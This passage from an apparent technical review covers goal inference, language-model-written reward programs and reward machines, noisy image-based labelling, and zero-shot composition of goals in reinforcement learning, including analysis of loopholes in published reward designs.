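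The weighting relies on planning, because someone with a particular word in mind should tend to choose moves that lead to it quickly. In the fitted model, each step that a move adds to the shortest route multiplies its probability relative to the best move by about 0.37. Suppose the tower reads "ink" and "pink" comes to mind as the player's goal. If the player then puts the T on top of the P, "pink" becomes much less likely, because she would have to take the T off to use the P. An observer who only completed words would still guess "pink".

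The researchers compared this model's guesses with those of 100 people over 16 rounds, using a measure of overlap that is 1 when the two distributions of guesses are identical. The best version, which kept only two words at a time, scored 0.35. An exact calculation over all possible words scored 0.31, and word completion without planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other, so the model explains only part of what people do.

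The differences between the models are modest, but the pattern of errors supports the same conclusion. In some rounds, the first moves suggested the wrong word because the player had moved those blocks only to reach others. People tended to stick with the wrong word, and so did the model that kept two words. Exact inference should avoid this mistake because it keeps every word under consideration.

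In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a description of a situation into a symbolic model of the environment and the agent, including the agent's possible goals. Another component extracts the agent's moves from images, and a Bayesian planner then calculates how likely each goal is.

In some of their tests, players collect keys on the way to a gem. The researchers kept the images the same but changed the rules, so that a key opened a door of a different colour or a door needed two keys. A player who fetches a red key may be heading for the gem behind the red door under one rule and for a different gem under another. The full system matched human judgements better than the alternatives in every domain. An alternative that used the same symbolic model but had the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, estimate the answers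 directly did significantly worse, though a newer language model might narrow that gap. The full system still assumes that all the goals on its list are equally likely at the outset, and evidence can favour an unusual goal only if that goal is already on the list.

For the bedroom games, the Goal Program Generator could in principle supply both the proposals and the prior. An observer who saw the player throw a ball could start with programs that contain a throw, then swap in other parts as play continued. A natural prior would be proportional to $e^{f(g)}$, the quantity the training loss uses to compare games. This prior would still give typical games more weight, so the observer would need more demonstrations to recognize a creative one. The likelihoods would also be much harder to compute than in the physics game, because a player in the bedroom makes a long series of movements, and nobody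 can simulate them all.

### When several programs fit

Even with unlimited computing power, an observer may be unable to tell from behaviour which program a player is following. Suppose she throws the red ball into the bin once and the blue ball once, then stops. She gets two points whether the program uses `count` or `count-once-per-objects`. The scores would differ only if she threw in a ball that had already scored. Ten more rounds of throwing each ball once would therefore do little to distinguish the two programs, but a single repeated throw would be strong evidence for `count`.

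In a room with only balls, an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the goal is "one point for each different ball" or "one point for each different object". To find out, the observer has to add a block to the room or ask what the goal is.

The size of the rewards is also hard to recover. In a softmax policy, behaviour depends on the score divided by a temperature, which represents how random the player's choices are. Multiplying both the points and the temperature by ten leaves every probability unchanged. A careless player with large rewards therefore looks the same as a careful player with small rewards, unless the observer has another way to know the reward size or the temperature.

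An observer can also mistake a step towards a goal for the goal itself. Someone who puts the bin on the bed may be preparing a game or tidying the floor. If she then throws balls into the bin, it becomes more likely that she was preparing a game, but she might equally have had two separate goals.

Priors settle some of these cases. A program listing the player's six exact launches as the only winning shots would give each a probability of 1/6, making its likelihood about 335,000 times that of the bounce program. But singling out one launch among 36,000 takes about 15 yes-or-no choices, and singling out six takes about 91. If each choice halves the prior, the reduction in the list's prior far outweighs its advantage in likelihood.

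The prior depends on the goal language. The bounce's penalty of 1,024 was based on ten extra choices. In a language with a primitive for bouncing, two might be enough. The penalty would then be 4, and the bounce would be the better explanation after one shot instead of three. Two observers who saw the same shots and calculated correctly could still disagree about the player's goal, because their languages make different goals easy to state.

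## Language models that write reward programs, and the link from symbols to the world

In most of the work described so far, people wrote the goal language and usually the goals as well. Since 2023, researchers have had language models write reward code from English task descriptions. Given "one point for each different ball that lands in the bin on the bed", a model could write the four-state reward machine for two balls. The machine also needs a separate component to detect when a ball has landed, using the simulator's variables or camera images, and this detection has been harder to automate.

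### Eureka and its successors

The best-known early system is *Eureka*, which Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023. A person supplies a short description of the task, the source code of a simulated environment, and a score that measures success. The system then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the code and writes a batch of candidate reward functions in Python.
2. A learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each candidate.
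3. The system measures each policy with the success score.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, along with statistics on how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes a new batch.

The statistics help the model find which part of a reward isn't working. Suppose a reward for opening a door has one term for touching the handle and another for turning it. If the second term stays near zero throughout training, the model can increase its weight or add a reward for an earlier step.

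Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. But people wrote the success score, so they had defined the goal in code before GPT-4 started. Eureka mainly automated the search for a reward that is easy to learn from.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes reward code from a compact description of the environment, and people can ask for changes after watching the resulting behaviour. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu and colleagues, 2023), a language model sets the terms and weights of a reward, and a motion optimizer finds suitable movements without training a policy.

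Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, object that Eureka and Text2Reward generally depend on information that only a simulator has, such as the exact position and orientation of every object. Both methods also usually need a lot of practice in simulation. A physical robot has to rely on cameras rather than exact positions, and trying out dozens of failed reward programs would wear out its joints.

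Later systems change different parts of Eureka's design. *InterEvolve*, which writes reward programs for humanoid robots, keeps the evolutionary search but divides each program into stages. ARM-FM produces a reward machine instead of free-form code. FLORA, by Xu and colleagues, replaces the simulator's variables with motion tracked in camera images, and tests candidate rewards on recorded demonstrations instead of training a policy for each one. Eureka's reported results come from a 2023 language model, so they probably understate what the same method could do today.

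### An automaton with its own labelling code

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a reward machine, code for its labelling function, and a short English instruction for each state. A second model, the critic, checks the draft for missing edge cases, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit, then either accepts it or lists changes. The two models repeat this for several rounds, and a person can replace the critic in any of them.

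One of their tasks comes from MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world puzzles. The agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal square. GPT-4o wrote this machine for it:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | the agent holds the key | key | 0.2 |
| key | the agent no longer holds the key | start | −0.2 |
| key | the door is open | door | 0.3 |
| door | the agent is on the goal square | finished | 1.0 |

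The labelling function for the first event is one line of Python:

```
def has_key(env):
    return env.carrying is not None and env.carrying.type == "key"
```

This code reads the simulator's record of what the agent is carrying, so the labels are exact if the code is correct. The prompt lists the records that the code may use. But some of the code works only for a particular map. In a puzzle with two doors, for example, the function for "entered the goal room" only checks whether the agent is in one of the five leftmost columns.

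The English instructions let the agent reuse what it learns in one task on others. In an ordinary reward machine, a state is only a number, and state 2 of one machine is unrelated to state 2 of another. ARM-FM converts each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and gives it to the policy. The policy then receives similar inputs for "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key", even if the two instructions belong to different machines.

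People still had to help with some tasks. In one puzzle, the model did not account for the agent dropping the key. In another, its machine gave too few intermediate rewards until a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. In Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks, the first machines led the agent to grasp the object and then leave it where it was, so a person rescaled the rewards.

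Even the revised Meta-World machine lets the agent collect reward by repeatedly grasping and dropping the object. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their rewards preserve the optimal policy as long as no loop through the machine earns a net reward and the final reward is large enough. They report that all their machines satisfy the condition on loops. But the machine they print for Meta-World gives 0.2 for reaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, and deducts only 0.4 when the gripper lets go and the machine returns to its first state. Each round therefore earns a net 0.2. Without discounting, twelve rounds earn 2.4, more than the 2.3 that the machine gives for carrying a grasped object to its goal. Deducting 0.6 for a drop would reduce the gain from each round to zero.

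### Results on four benchmarks

Creus Castanyer and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds and presented most of them as learning curves. On three hard MiniGrid puzzles, an agent with a generated reward machine achieved almost perfect reward. The same learning algorithm made no progress without the machine, even with a bonus for exploring. A language model that chose the actions itself also made no progress.

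In a Minecraft-like 3D world, the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond, and only the diamond earned a reward. With a generated machine, which needed no human correction, the agent consistently completed the whole sequence, while the agent without one made almost no progress. On Meta-World, the machines led to higher success rates than a sparse reward in most of the five tasks.

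These comparisons show that intermediate rewards help a lot when the final reward is rare. They don't show how close the generated machines come to an expert's, because the main baselines had no comparable breakdown of the task. For this test, the researchers replaced Meta-World's own hand-written dense rewards with a sparse reward.

The fourth benchmark, XLand-MiniGrid, combines rules and goals to generate many tasks. The researchers trained a single agent on up to ten of these at once. With both the machine's rewards and the embeddings, the agent kept a high success rate. With the rewards alone, it made some progress but struggled because it couldn't tell which subgoal was active. With the embeddings alone, its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew.

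The zero-shot test, in which an agent attempts a new task without further training, also used XLand-MiniGrid. The agent learned tasks A and B, then received a new reward machine for task C, whose instructions, such as "pick up a blue key", resembled ones from training. It solved task C. Creus Castanyer and colleagues specify that they mean generalization to new combinations within one domain, not transfer to another. They give individual examples, which show that this generalization can happen but not how often.

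Open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote reward machines, code and instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, in a test of how model size affects correctness. Larger models got all three right more often, and Qwen3-32B did especially well. Mistral-Small was better at writing the automaton than the labelling code, so the two skills are partly separate. The judge was another Qwen model, which may miss the same mistakes as the models it judges, so its verdicts are weaker evidence than running each machine on known examples.

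### One false label in 500 steps

When the labels come from images, even a small error rate matters. Suppose a labelling function wrongly reports an event in 1% of steps, and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false report in 500 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

In the ball game, one false report that the red ball has landed moves the machine from "neither" to "red" and gives the player a point. The machine never returns to "neither", so the player gets nothing when the red ball really lands. If the blue ball's label has the same error rate, a player who stands still gets both points within 500 steps 98.7% of the time, and doing so takes about 150 steps on average. An agent trained on these rewards would have little reason to learn to throw.

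A missed landing does less damage than a false one, because the player can fetch the ball and throw it again, whereas a false landing stays in the reward machine's memory until the game ends.

Real errors are often not independent. A shadow might make an empty bin look full for 50 steps at a time. If errors come in such blocks, 500 steps contain only ten chances for an error, and the probability of a false report falls to 9.6% at the same average error rate. But errors with a consistent cause can be worse for learning, because the agent may learn that standing in a certain place produces the shadow and earns the point.

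*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of label errors in GeoGrid, an 8×8 grid world with six coloured shapes. In one task, the agent had to visit all six, with red ones before blue and blue before green. The researchers flipped each label independently with a fixed probability. When 0.5% of labels were flipped, the reward machine was in the wrong state at some point in 15% of episodes. This rose to 46% of episodes when 2% were flipped, and 75% when 5% were. Agents that treated the labels as correct succeeded in 98% of episodes without flips, but in only 84%, 55% and 16% at the three error rates.

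Most individual flips were harmless. The machine changes state only on certain combinations of labels, which protects it from many errors. But an average episode in the dataset has about 47 steps with five labels each, so even at the lowest error rate, about 69% of such episodes would contain at least one flip. Longer tasks give more chances for an error that matters.

### Vision-language models as noisy labellers

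RM-VLM, a system by Parac and colleagues, gets its labels from Gemma 4 31B, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model answers a separate question for each predicate, such as "Is the drawer open?", while the reward machine keeps track of what has already happened. A model that judges the whole task from single images has no such record. When Parac and colleagues had the model estimate progress on "reach a triangle, then a circle", its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order of the images. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they split the recording at the first subgoal and had the model judge each part separately.

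Because the labels can be wrong, RM-VLM keeps a belief $b$, which gives each machine state a probability. If the labeller reports the set of predicates $\tilde{L}$, the updated belief is

$$b'(u') \;\propto\; \sum_{u} b(u) \sum_{L} P(L \mid u)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u']\,P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$$

The inner sum runs over every set of predicates $L$ that might really hold. $P(L \mid u)$ is the probability of each set in machine state $u$, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ keeps only the sets that would move the machine from $u$ to $u'$, and $P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$ comes from the labeller's known error rates.

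In Parac and colleagues' worked example, an agent has to reach a red object on a grid of 64 cells, six of which contain an object with a colour and a shape. The labeller detects 90% of the predicates that hold and wrongly reports 5% of those that don't. If it reports "red" but no shape, the belief that the agent hasn't reached a red object stays at 94%, because every red object on the grid is also a circle or a triangle. If it reports "red" and "circle", the belief that the agent has succeeded rises to 84%.

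The agent's reward is the change in the expected total reward from the machine so far. Suppose landing a red ball is worth one point, and the estimated probability that the ball has landed rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent then receives 0.7 points instead of a full point for a landing that may not have happened.

In the GeoGrid test with flipped labels, agents with a belief succeeded in 91%, 79% and 52% of episodes at the three error rates, compared with 84%, 55% and 16% for agents that trusted the labels. Agents with a simpler belief, which didn't include knowledge of which predicates occur together, failed completely at the two higher rates.

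The vision-language model was very accurate on GeoGrid and in a 3D world where the agent picks up boxes and balls. It did much worse in a simulated robot scene with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. It was right about whether the window was fully open in 59.0% of images, while always answering "no" would have been right in 63.9%.

For speed, RM-VLM trains a small neural network to reproduce the vision-language model's labels. On GeoGrid, the small network's accuracy was 100.0% after rounding, compared with 99.6% for the vision-language model, probably because it learned the common pattern and ignored scattered mistakes. On the window, its accuracy was 58.3%, slightly below the vision-language model's. Training on more labels can average out random errors, but the network also learns consistent mistakes in the labels.

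Even so, agents learned to open both the drawer and the window in 98% of episodes, the same as with perfect labels. The machine for this task includes the rule that both must be unlocked before they can open, and the model labelled the locks correctly in at least 97% of images. Agents that treated the labels as correct succeeded in only 59% of episodes, but their machine lacked the extra states for the locks, so the belief wasn't the only difference between the two groups.

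RM-VLM's success rates ranged from 53% to 100% across the twelve tasks, with five seeds each. On every task, it beat both direct imitation of the recorded behaviour and methods that had a vision-language model judge the whole task. Its lowest rate was for closing the drawer and window and then locking both, where perfect labels would have given 97%. A different learning algorithm raised success on this task to 92% with the same noisy reward, but lowered it on the two tasks with the cube. The damage from bad labels therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

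In the policy experiments, experts rather than the language model wrote the predicates, the reward machines and the probabilities $P(L \mid u)$. Parac and colleagues tested in separate experiments how well the model could write these. When it generated both the predicates and the machines, its machines matched the experts' in 114 of 120 runs, but it had to split each task into independent parts to do this. When it used the experts' predicates to write a single machine for the whole task, it failed in all ten runs on each of three robot tasks that can be done in more than one order.

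Estimating the labeller's error rates also required a set of trajectories with correct labels. People described each scene in words, and those descriptions contain useful knowledge. For example, the model was over 99% accurate on whether the cube was in the drawer, but the prompt included a rule that a cube out of view must be there. Someone would have to write a different rule for a room with other hiding places.

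### Predicates learned from recordings

A labelling function can also be an ordinary classifier. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), the agent first learns to recognize each predicate from recordings in which each step is labelled with the predicates that hold. It can then run any reward machine built from those predicates on its own predictions to generate rewards for tasks that don't appear in the recordings.

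The method also estimates how close the agent is to making each predicate true or false. With five predicates, this takes ten estimates. There are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, logically different formulas over five predicates, so learning one estimate per formula is out of the question. The method instead combines the ten:

$$V_{\varphi \vee \psi} \approx \max(V_\varphi, V_\psi) \qquad\quad V_{\varphi \wedge \psi} \approx \min(V_\varphi, V_\psi)$$

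The second rule can be badly wrong. An agent next to both a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, so under the rule it counts as close to a red triangle, even if the only red triangle is on the other side of the grid. Li and colleagues use these estimates only for potential-based shaping, so the errors can slow learning but shouldn't change which policy is best.

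The recordings for GeoGrid came from an agent that moved at random. Policies trained on the agent's own rewards visited all six shapes in 94% of episodes. They also repeated a sequence of three visits an average of 5.36 times per episode, compared with a maximum of three in the recordings. All results are averages over five training runs.

The second domain was a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. People controlled the arm to make the recordings. No recording involved more than one box, but the agent learned to pick up all three in a given order. It also learned to find and lift a green box that might be in a closed drawer, with an average return of 0.61 out of 1. Without the estimates of closeness, it learned none of the three robot tasks.

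Li and colleagues also trained a network on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task directly. In the robot domain, policies trained on this network's predictions earned high predicted rewards but almost no real ones. Learning the parts and combining them by rule worked much better in this domain, where the recordings contained many examples of each part but few or none of the complete tasks.

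People still chose the vocabulary of predicates and wrote the labelling function that produced the labels from the simulator. Li and colleagues suggest that human annotators could provide the labels instead. In Parac and colleagues' later comparison, agents on GeoGrid eventually did equally well when a vision-language model provided the labels. But GeoGrid is the domain where that model made almost no mistakes, and the comparison didn't include the robot arm with three boxes.

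### Programs that read motion

FLORA's reward program uses measurements, such as the distance between a gripper and a handle, instead of yes-or-no predicates. It gets these measurements from camera images in three steps. First, a person or an object detector marks the important regions, such as the gripper and the handle, once for each kind of task. An image-matching model then finds the same regions at the start of each new episode. Finally, a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions, and the system expresses the points' positions relative to the objects, so moving the camera or the whole scene should make little difference.

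A language model writes a program that turns these positions into a progress score. A separate optimizer adjusts the program's numbers, such as the distance at which a grasp counts as close. The method uses only five successful demonstrations to judge each program, three to fit the numbers and two to check the result. A good program produces a score that rises over time, and it identifies the same stages of the task as GPT-4.1, which labels the demonstrations. The language model uses the results to revise the program, much as in Eureka, but without training a policy in each round.

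The progress score serves as the potential in a shaped reward. Under ordinary shaping, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same return as one that never touched it. FLORA therefore adds bonuses for milestones and keeps credit for the highest one reached, even after a drop. Xu and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged and conclude that it rules out reward hacking. The proof assumes an infinite sequence of discounted rewards. It no longer applies if training treats the end of an episode as final while the robot still holds its milestone bonuses, because the return then includes a leftover term that depends on the robot's behaviour. Shaping also can't correct a mistaken success signal, and on their physical robot that signal came from a classifier.

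Agents trained with FLORA's rewards succeeded in 96% of attempts on four simple Meta-World tasks and 42% on four difficult ones, the latter nearly twice the rate of the best competing method. Xu and colleagues then trained a physical robot arm. After 20 minutes of training, it opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 attempts at each task. The strongest competing reward model needed 40 minutes to match this. After an hour, the arm unscrewed a light bulb in nine of 20 attempts, while the competing methods had no successes.

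The researchers also reused the box-opening reward unchanged in five new conditions, although the robot had to learn a new policy for each. After 30 minutes of training, it succeeded in 20 and 19 of 20 attempts with the box in two new positions, 15 with the camera turned by almost 45 degrees, and 18 and 17 with two new boxes. With the competing reward model, it succeeded ten times in the easiest condition and at most twice in each of the others.

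Some of this robustness comes from the tracked motion and some from the program. To separate their effects, Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that received the same motion. The network's score followed progress in successful attempts slightly better than the program's (a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97), but it was worse at ranking successes above partial successes and random movements (0.60 against 0.80). With objects in new positions, the program's advantage in ranking was smaller (0.57 against the network's 0.52). The program seems to have helped most with recognizing failures, which the demonstrations didn't contain, while the robustness to new positions probably comes more from the tracking.

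### What still needs a person

The table compares who or what did each part of the work in the main experiments.

| System | Choice of predicates or measurements | Structure of the goal | Link to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM-FM | language model | language model, with human corrections on some tasks | model-written code that reads the simulator |
| RM-VLM | experts (a model in separate tests) | experts (a model in separate tests) | vision-language model, with error rates from correctly labelled recordings |
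| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | experts | experts | classifier trained on correctly labelled recordings |
| FLORA | regions marked by a person or a detector, then a language model | language model, from five demonstrations | image matching and point tracking |

Language models can now write the structure of a short task with a few clear stages, which used to take an expert. They can also propose predicates when given a description of the scene. Labelling from images works well for large, unobstructed differences such as the colour of a shape, but a recent vision-language model failed on a half-open window. None of the four systems went all the way from an English sentence to a trained policy using only images, without correct labels, demonstrations or simulator variables.

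Checking the result is the least automated part. ARM-FM, RM-VLM and Ground-Compose-Reinforce were all tested in simulators that could determine whether the agent had succeeded. Parac and colleagues also used such tests during training to select the best version of each policy. In a real child's bedroom, no simulator would record where the balls landed, so even if the agent's own labels showed a perfect score, someone would have to watch it play to check that it had thrown any balls.

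## Whether composed goals help agents generalize

Even with a goal program and a working labelling function, an agent still has to learn how to achieve the goal, often from scratch. If goals share parts, an agent that has practised some of them might be able to pursue others without further training, which researchers call zero-shot generalization. The term covers three different abilities:

- Handling new combinations of known parts. An agent that can throw balls into the bin and stack blocks on the desk has to throw a block onto the desk.
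- Pursuing known goals in new environments. The agent has to play the same ball game in a room with different furniture.
- Pursuing goals that need new primitives. The game now involves a skipping rope, and the goal language has no predicate for it.

Nearly all the positive evidence concerns new combinations.

### Why averaging routes fails

Combining an agent's behaviours is the simplest way to reuse what it has learned, but it can fail. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat that averages the best routes for two goals can miss both small cheeses. The best route to all three cheeses includes a stretch from one small cheese to the other, which is part of neither original route.

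Chaining behaviours can also be wasteful. Suppose an agent has to visit a blue zone and then a green one. One blue zone is 2 metres away but 6 metres from the green zone, while another is 4 metres away and only 1 metre from the green zone. An agent that always takes the shortest route to its next subgoal travels 8 metres instead of 5.

### Combining values instead

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, describe tasks for which an agent can combine what it has learned and still act optimally. Each task ends when the agent reaches one of several goal states, for example by picking up an object. The agent learns an extended value function $\bar{Q}(s, g, a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then heading for goal $g$. A large penalty for ending at any other goal keeps the estimates for different goals separate.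 The agent can then combine tasks $A$ and $B$ as follows:

$$\bar{Q}_{A \wedge B} = \min(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B) \qquad \bar{Q}_{A \vee B} = \max(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B) \qquad \bar{Q}_{\neg A} = \bar{Q}_{\text{all}} + \bar{Q}_{\text{none}} - \bar{Q}_A$$

Here "all" is the task in which every goal is desirable, and "none" is the task in which no goal is.

One of their tests is a video game in which the agent collects coloured squares and circles. Suppose each step costs 0.1, a wanted object is worth 2 and an unwanted one −0.1. The table shows the value of heading for each of four objects:

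| Object | Steps away | Blue | Square | Blue and square | Blue or square | Not blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Beige square | 3 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Beige circle | 5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Blue square | 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.9 |

The agent heads for the object with the highest value in the relevant column. For "blue and square", that is the blue square, even though it is the farthest away. Ordinary value functions would not have been enough because they reflect only the best available goal, which here is the circle for "blue" and the beige square for "square". Neither function contains any information about the blue square.

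Some earlier methods approximated "and" by averaging. If the blue square were 14 steps away, its value would be 0.6, and an agent that averaged the first two columns would prefer the blue circle at 0.75. Taking the minimum avoids this mistake because it always compares two values for the same object, which the minimum in Ground-Compose-Reinforce does not always do.

In a grid world with four rooms, an agent learned two tasks: reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. It could then solve all 16 tasks the algebra can build from them, including "top or left, but not both". In general, $K$ base tasks can give up to $2^{2^K}$ combinations.

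These numbers make the logic look more powerful than it is. In the table's last three columns, each object's value is always one of two numbers, one for when the object is wanted and one for when it is unwanted. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this always holds under the algebra's assumptions. The agent therefore needs only the value functions for "all" and "none", and each task is just a choice of which goals to want. Four rooms have $2^4 = 16$ subsets, which are the 16 tasks. In their experiments, learning more base tasks did not improve final performance. The agent can solve new combinations because it learned in training how to reach every goal, and the logical expression only selects among those goals.

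### What the algebra assumes

The rules are exact only if all tasks share the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics, and differ only in the rewards at their goal states. If tasks also had different rewards along the way, the best path to an object could differ from task to task, and the minimum would compare values for different paths. A full Boolean algebra also requires goal states to have only two possible rewards.

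These assumptions exclude many of the goals that motivate goal programs. The algebra's "and" refers to a single end state that satisfies both tasks, so it can't express the rat's goal of collecting three cheeses in one trip. It also can't express a goal that awards one point for each different ball, because those points come during play. Skill Machines, a later extension, use a reward machine to carry out composed tasks in sequence. Li and colleagues object that this approach still needs a compact set of goal states that someone can list in advance.

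The rules can also fail when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent wants to reach room A or room B and has to choose between two chutes. The first leads to A or B with equal probability. The second leads to A with probability 60% and otherwise to a room the agent doesn't want. Taking the maximum over the two goals scores the first chute at 50% and the second at 60%, so the agent picks the second, although the first is certain to reach a room it wants. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every set of wanted goals can require a different action, and 16 goals give 65,535 such sets.

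Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that the composed policies were still optimal or very close to it in additional tests that broke their assumptions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found a larger effect when they made the agent slip in a random direction with a probability of up to 50%. Both the original method and their simplified one stayed close to the optimum when the agent rarely slipped, but they got worse as slipping increased, and the original method declined more sharply.

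Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that errors build up as the original method combines learned estimates, and that "not" is especially harmful. The minimum and maximum each return one of the estimates unchanged, whereas "not" adds and subtracts three. If each estimate can be off by 0.2, the result of "not" can be off by 0.6. The difference between the methods disappeared in the game with coloured objects, which they attribute to the game's simpler tasks.

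### Agents that follow formulas

Other researchers train one policy on many temporal-logic formulas, then test it on new ones. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends this idea to teams of agents. It divides earlier methods into those that encode a formula or automaton directly and those that split it into subtasks.

LTL2Action, which Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues published in 2021, belongs to the first group. After each step, a neural network encodes the structure of the remaining formula and passes the encoding to the policy. GCRL-LTL, from 2023, learns to reach individual goals, such as a letter or a coloured zone, and searches the formula's automaton for a sequence of these goals.

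*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a policy on sequences instead of formulas. Each step specifies what to reach and what to avoid in the meantime. Training starts with one-step sequences and moves on to longer ones as the agent improves. To follow a new formula, the system builds its automaton, lists the sequences that would satisfy it, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This lets the policy take later subgoals into account, so if it has to reach blue and then green, it can choose the blue zone near the green one.

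One of DeepLTL's test environments is LetterWorld, a 7×7 grid with 12 letters that each appear twice in random positions. The training sequences had at most three steps. One test formula required at least four letters, some in a certain order, and DeepLTL satisfied it in every run. Across 16 complex formulas in three environments, its success rates ranged from 86% to 100%. On every formula, it did at least as well as LTL2Action (7% to 100%) and GCRL-LTL (0% to 100%).

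Chaining separate behaviours can take more steps, even when the agent succeeds. On two LetterWorld formulas, DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL both succeeded every time, but GCRL-LTL, which chains behaviours, needed about 21 and 26 steps on average, compared with about 12 and 9 for DeepLTL.

Later work focuses on logical structure within a single step. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, argue that existing methods fall short when several predicates can hold at once and interact. They give the policy a sequence of short Boolean formulas and test it in an environment based on chess. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in a paper with the same title, add an attention mechanism so that the policy can take future subgoals into account. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task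 Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, use automata whose states carry information about the rest of the task, and report success on complex formulas where existing methods fail.

### From two or three subgoals to five

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five agents on formulas like those used in training and on longer, held-out ones. A typical training formula is "avoid *a* and *b* until you reach *c*, then avoid *d* and *e* until you reach *f*". The training-type formulas have 2.6 subgoals on average, and the held-out ones all have five. The agents include RAD-embeddings, which encodes the whole automaton, and GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy only the current subgoal. Guo's group also developed GenZ-LTL.

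Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, so a lower success rate doesn't by itself show poor generalization. If an agent fails at each subgoal independently with the same probability, its success rate on five subgoals should be roughly its rate on the training-type formulas raised to the power $5/2.6$. The table gives this prediction in brackets, after the two measured success rates. Letter is a version of LetterWorld, and in Zone a simulated robot moves among coloured regions.

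| Agent | What the policy receives | Letter | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the whole remaining formula | 59% → 1% (36%) | 58% → 4% (35%) |
| RAD-embeddings | the whole automaton | 91% → 79% (83%) | 92% → 69% (85%) |
| GCRL-LTL | one goal at a time | 76% → 66% (59%) | 85% → 63% (73%) |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 83% → 70% (70%) | 84% → 71% (72%) |
| GenZ-LTL | the current subgoal | 98% → 94% (96%) | 98% → 96% (96%) |

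The success rates of DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL fall about as much as length alone would predict, so both seem to handle each part of a long formula about as well as in a short one. LTL2Action does far worse than length alone would predict. It has to process formulas of a size that was not in its training data, whereas GenZ-LTL always receives a subgoal similar to those it was trained on. When Jackermeier and Abate trained LTL2Action on more complex formulas, it performed worse.

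In other tests, some agents struggled with "or". Guo and colleagues varied the number of letters that would count as reaching a subgoal, and the success rates of LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to fall as they added options. Adding options can't make a task harder, since anything that achieves "reach *a*" also achieves "reach *a* or *b*", but a longer list of options is apparently unfamiliar input for their networks.

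In these formulas, "not" usually marks something to avoid on the way, whereas in the task algebra "not blue" means ending at an object of another colour. When there was more to avoid, all the agents succeeded less often, and all except GenZ-LTL committed many more violations. Tasks without an end were especially difficult. When agents had to keep visiting five letters while avoiding six others, GCRL-LTL touched a forbidden letter in 56% of runs and DeepLTL in 37%, even though the formula stated exactly what to avoid. Their rates on the held-out formulas with five subgoals were 10% and 3%. GenZ-LTL, which treats avoidance as a hard constraint, touched a forbidden letter in 3% of runs on the endless task.

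### New surroundings and new symbols

Most of these environments place letters or zones at random in every episode, so the agents get some practice with new layouts. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues set a harder test by varying both the reward machine and the grid world. They drew the two independently, so most pairs were impossible, such as a task to open a red door in a layout with no doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost no problems, but they did far better when training concentrated on solvable pairs at the edge of their ability. This advantage held on a separate set of 150 hand-designed problems. All of these agents used reward machines, so a symbolic goal was not enough without a suitable range of training environments.

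Guo and colleagues also took policies trained on a single robot and used them to control several robots at once. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of runs when each robot had its own tasks, but in 69% when robots had to be in zones of the same colour at the same time. DeepLTL's rates were 63% and 51%. A central program tracked the overall formula, and the tests did not account for collisions.

Sometimes a goal transfers to a new environment but the behaviour doesn't. FLORA's reward program for opening a box still worked with new boxes and camera angles, but the robot had to learn a new policy each time.

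There is little evidence that agents can handle new primitives. A policy trained on 12 letters has no learned representation of a thirteenth, and Guo and colleagues list adaptation to unseen predicates as an open problem. Describing subgoals in words may help, as in ARM-FM's zero-shot test, but the instructions there closely resembled ones from training. In the bedroom games, the researchers added a special predicate for the colour of the rug, even though the games reuse many of the same parts.

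### Denser rewards, subgoals or symbols

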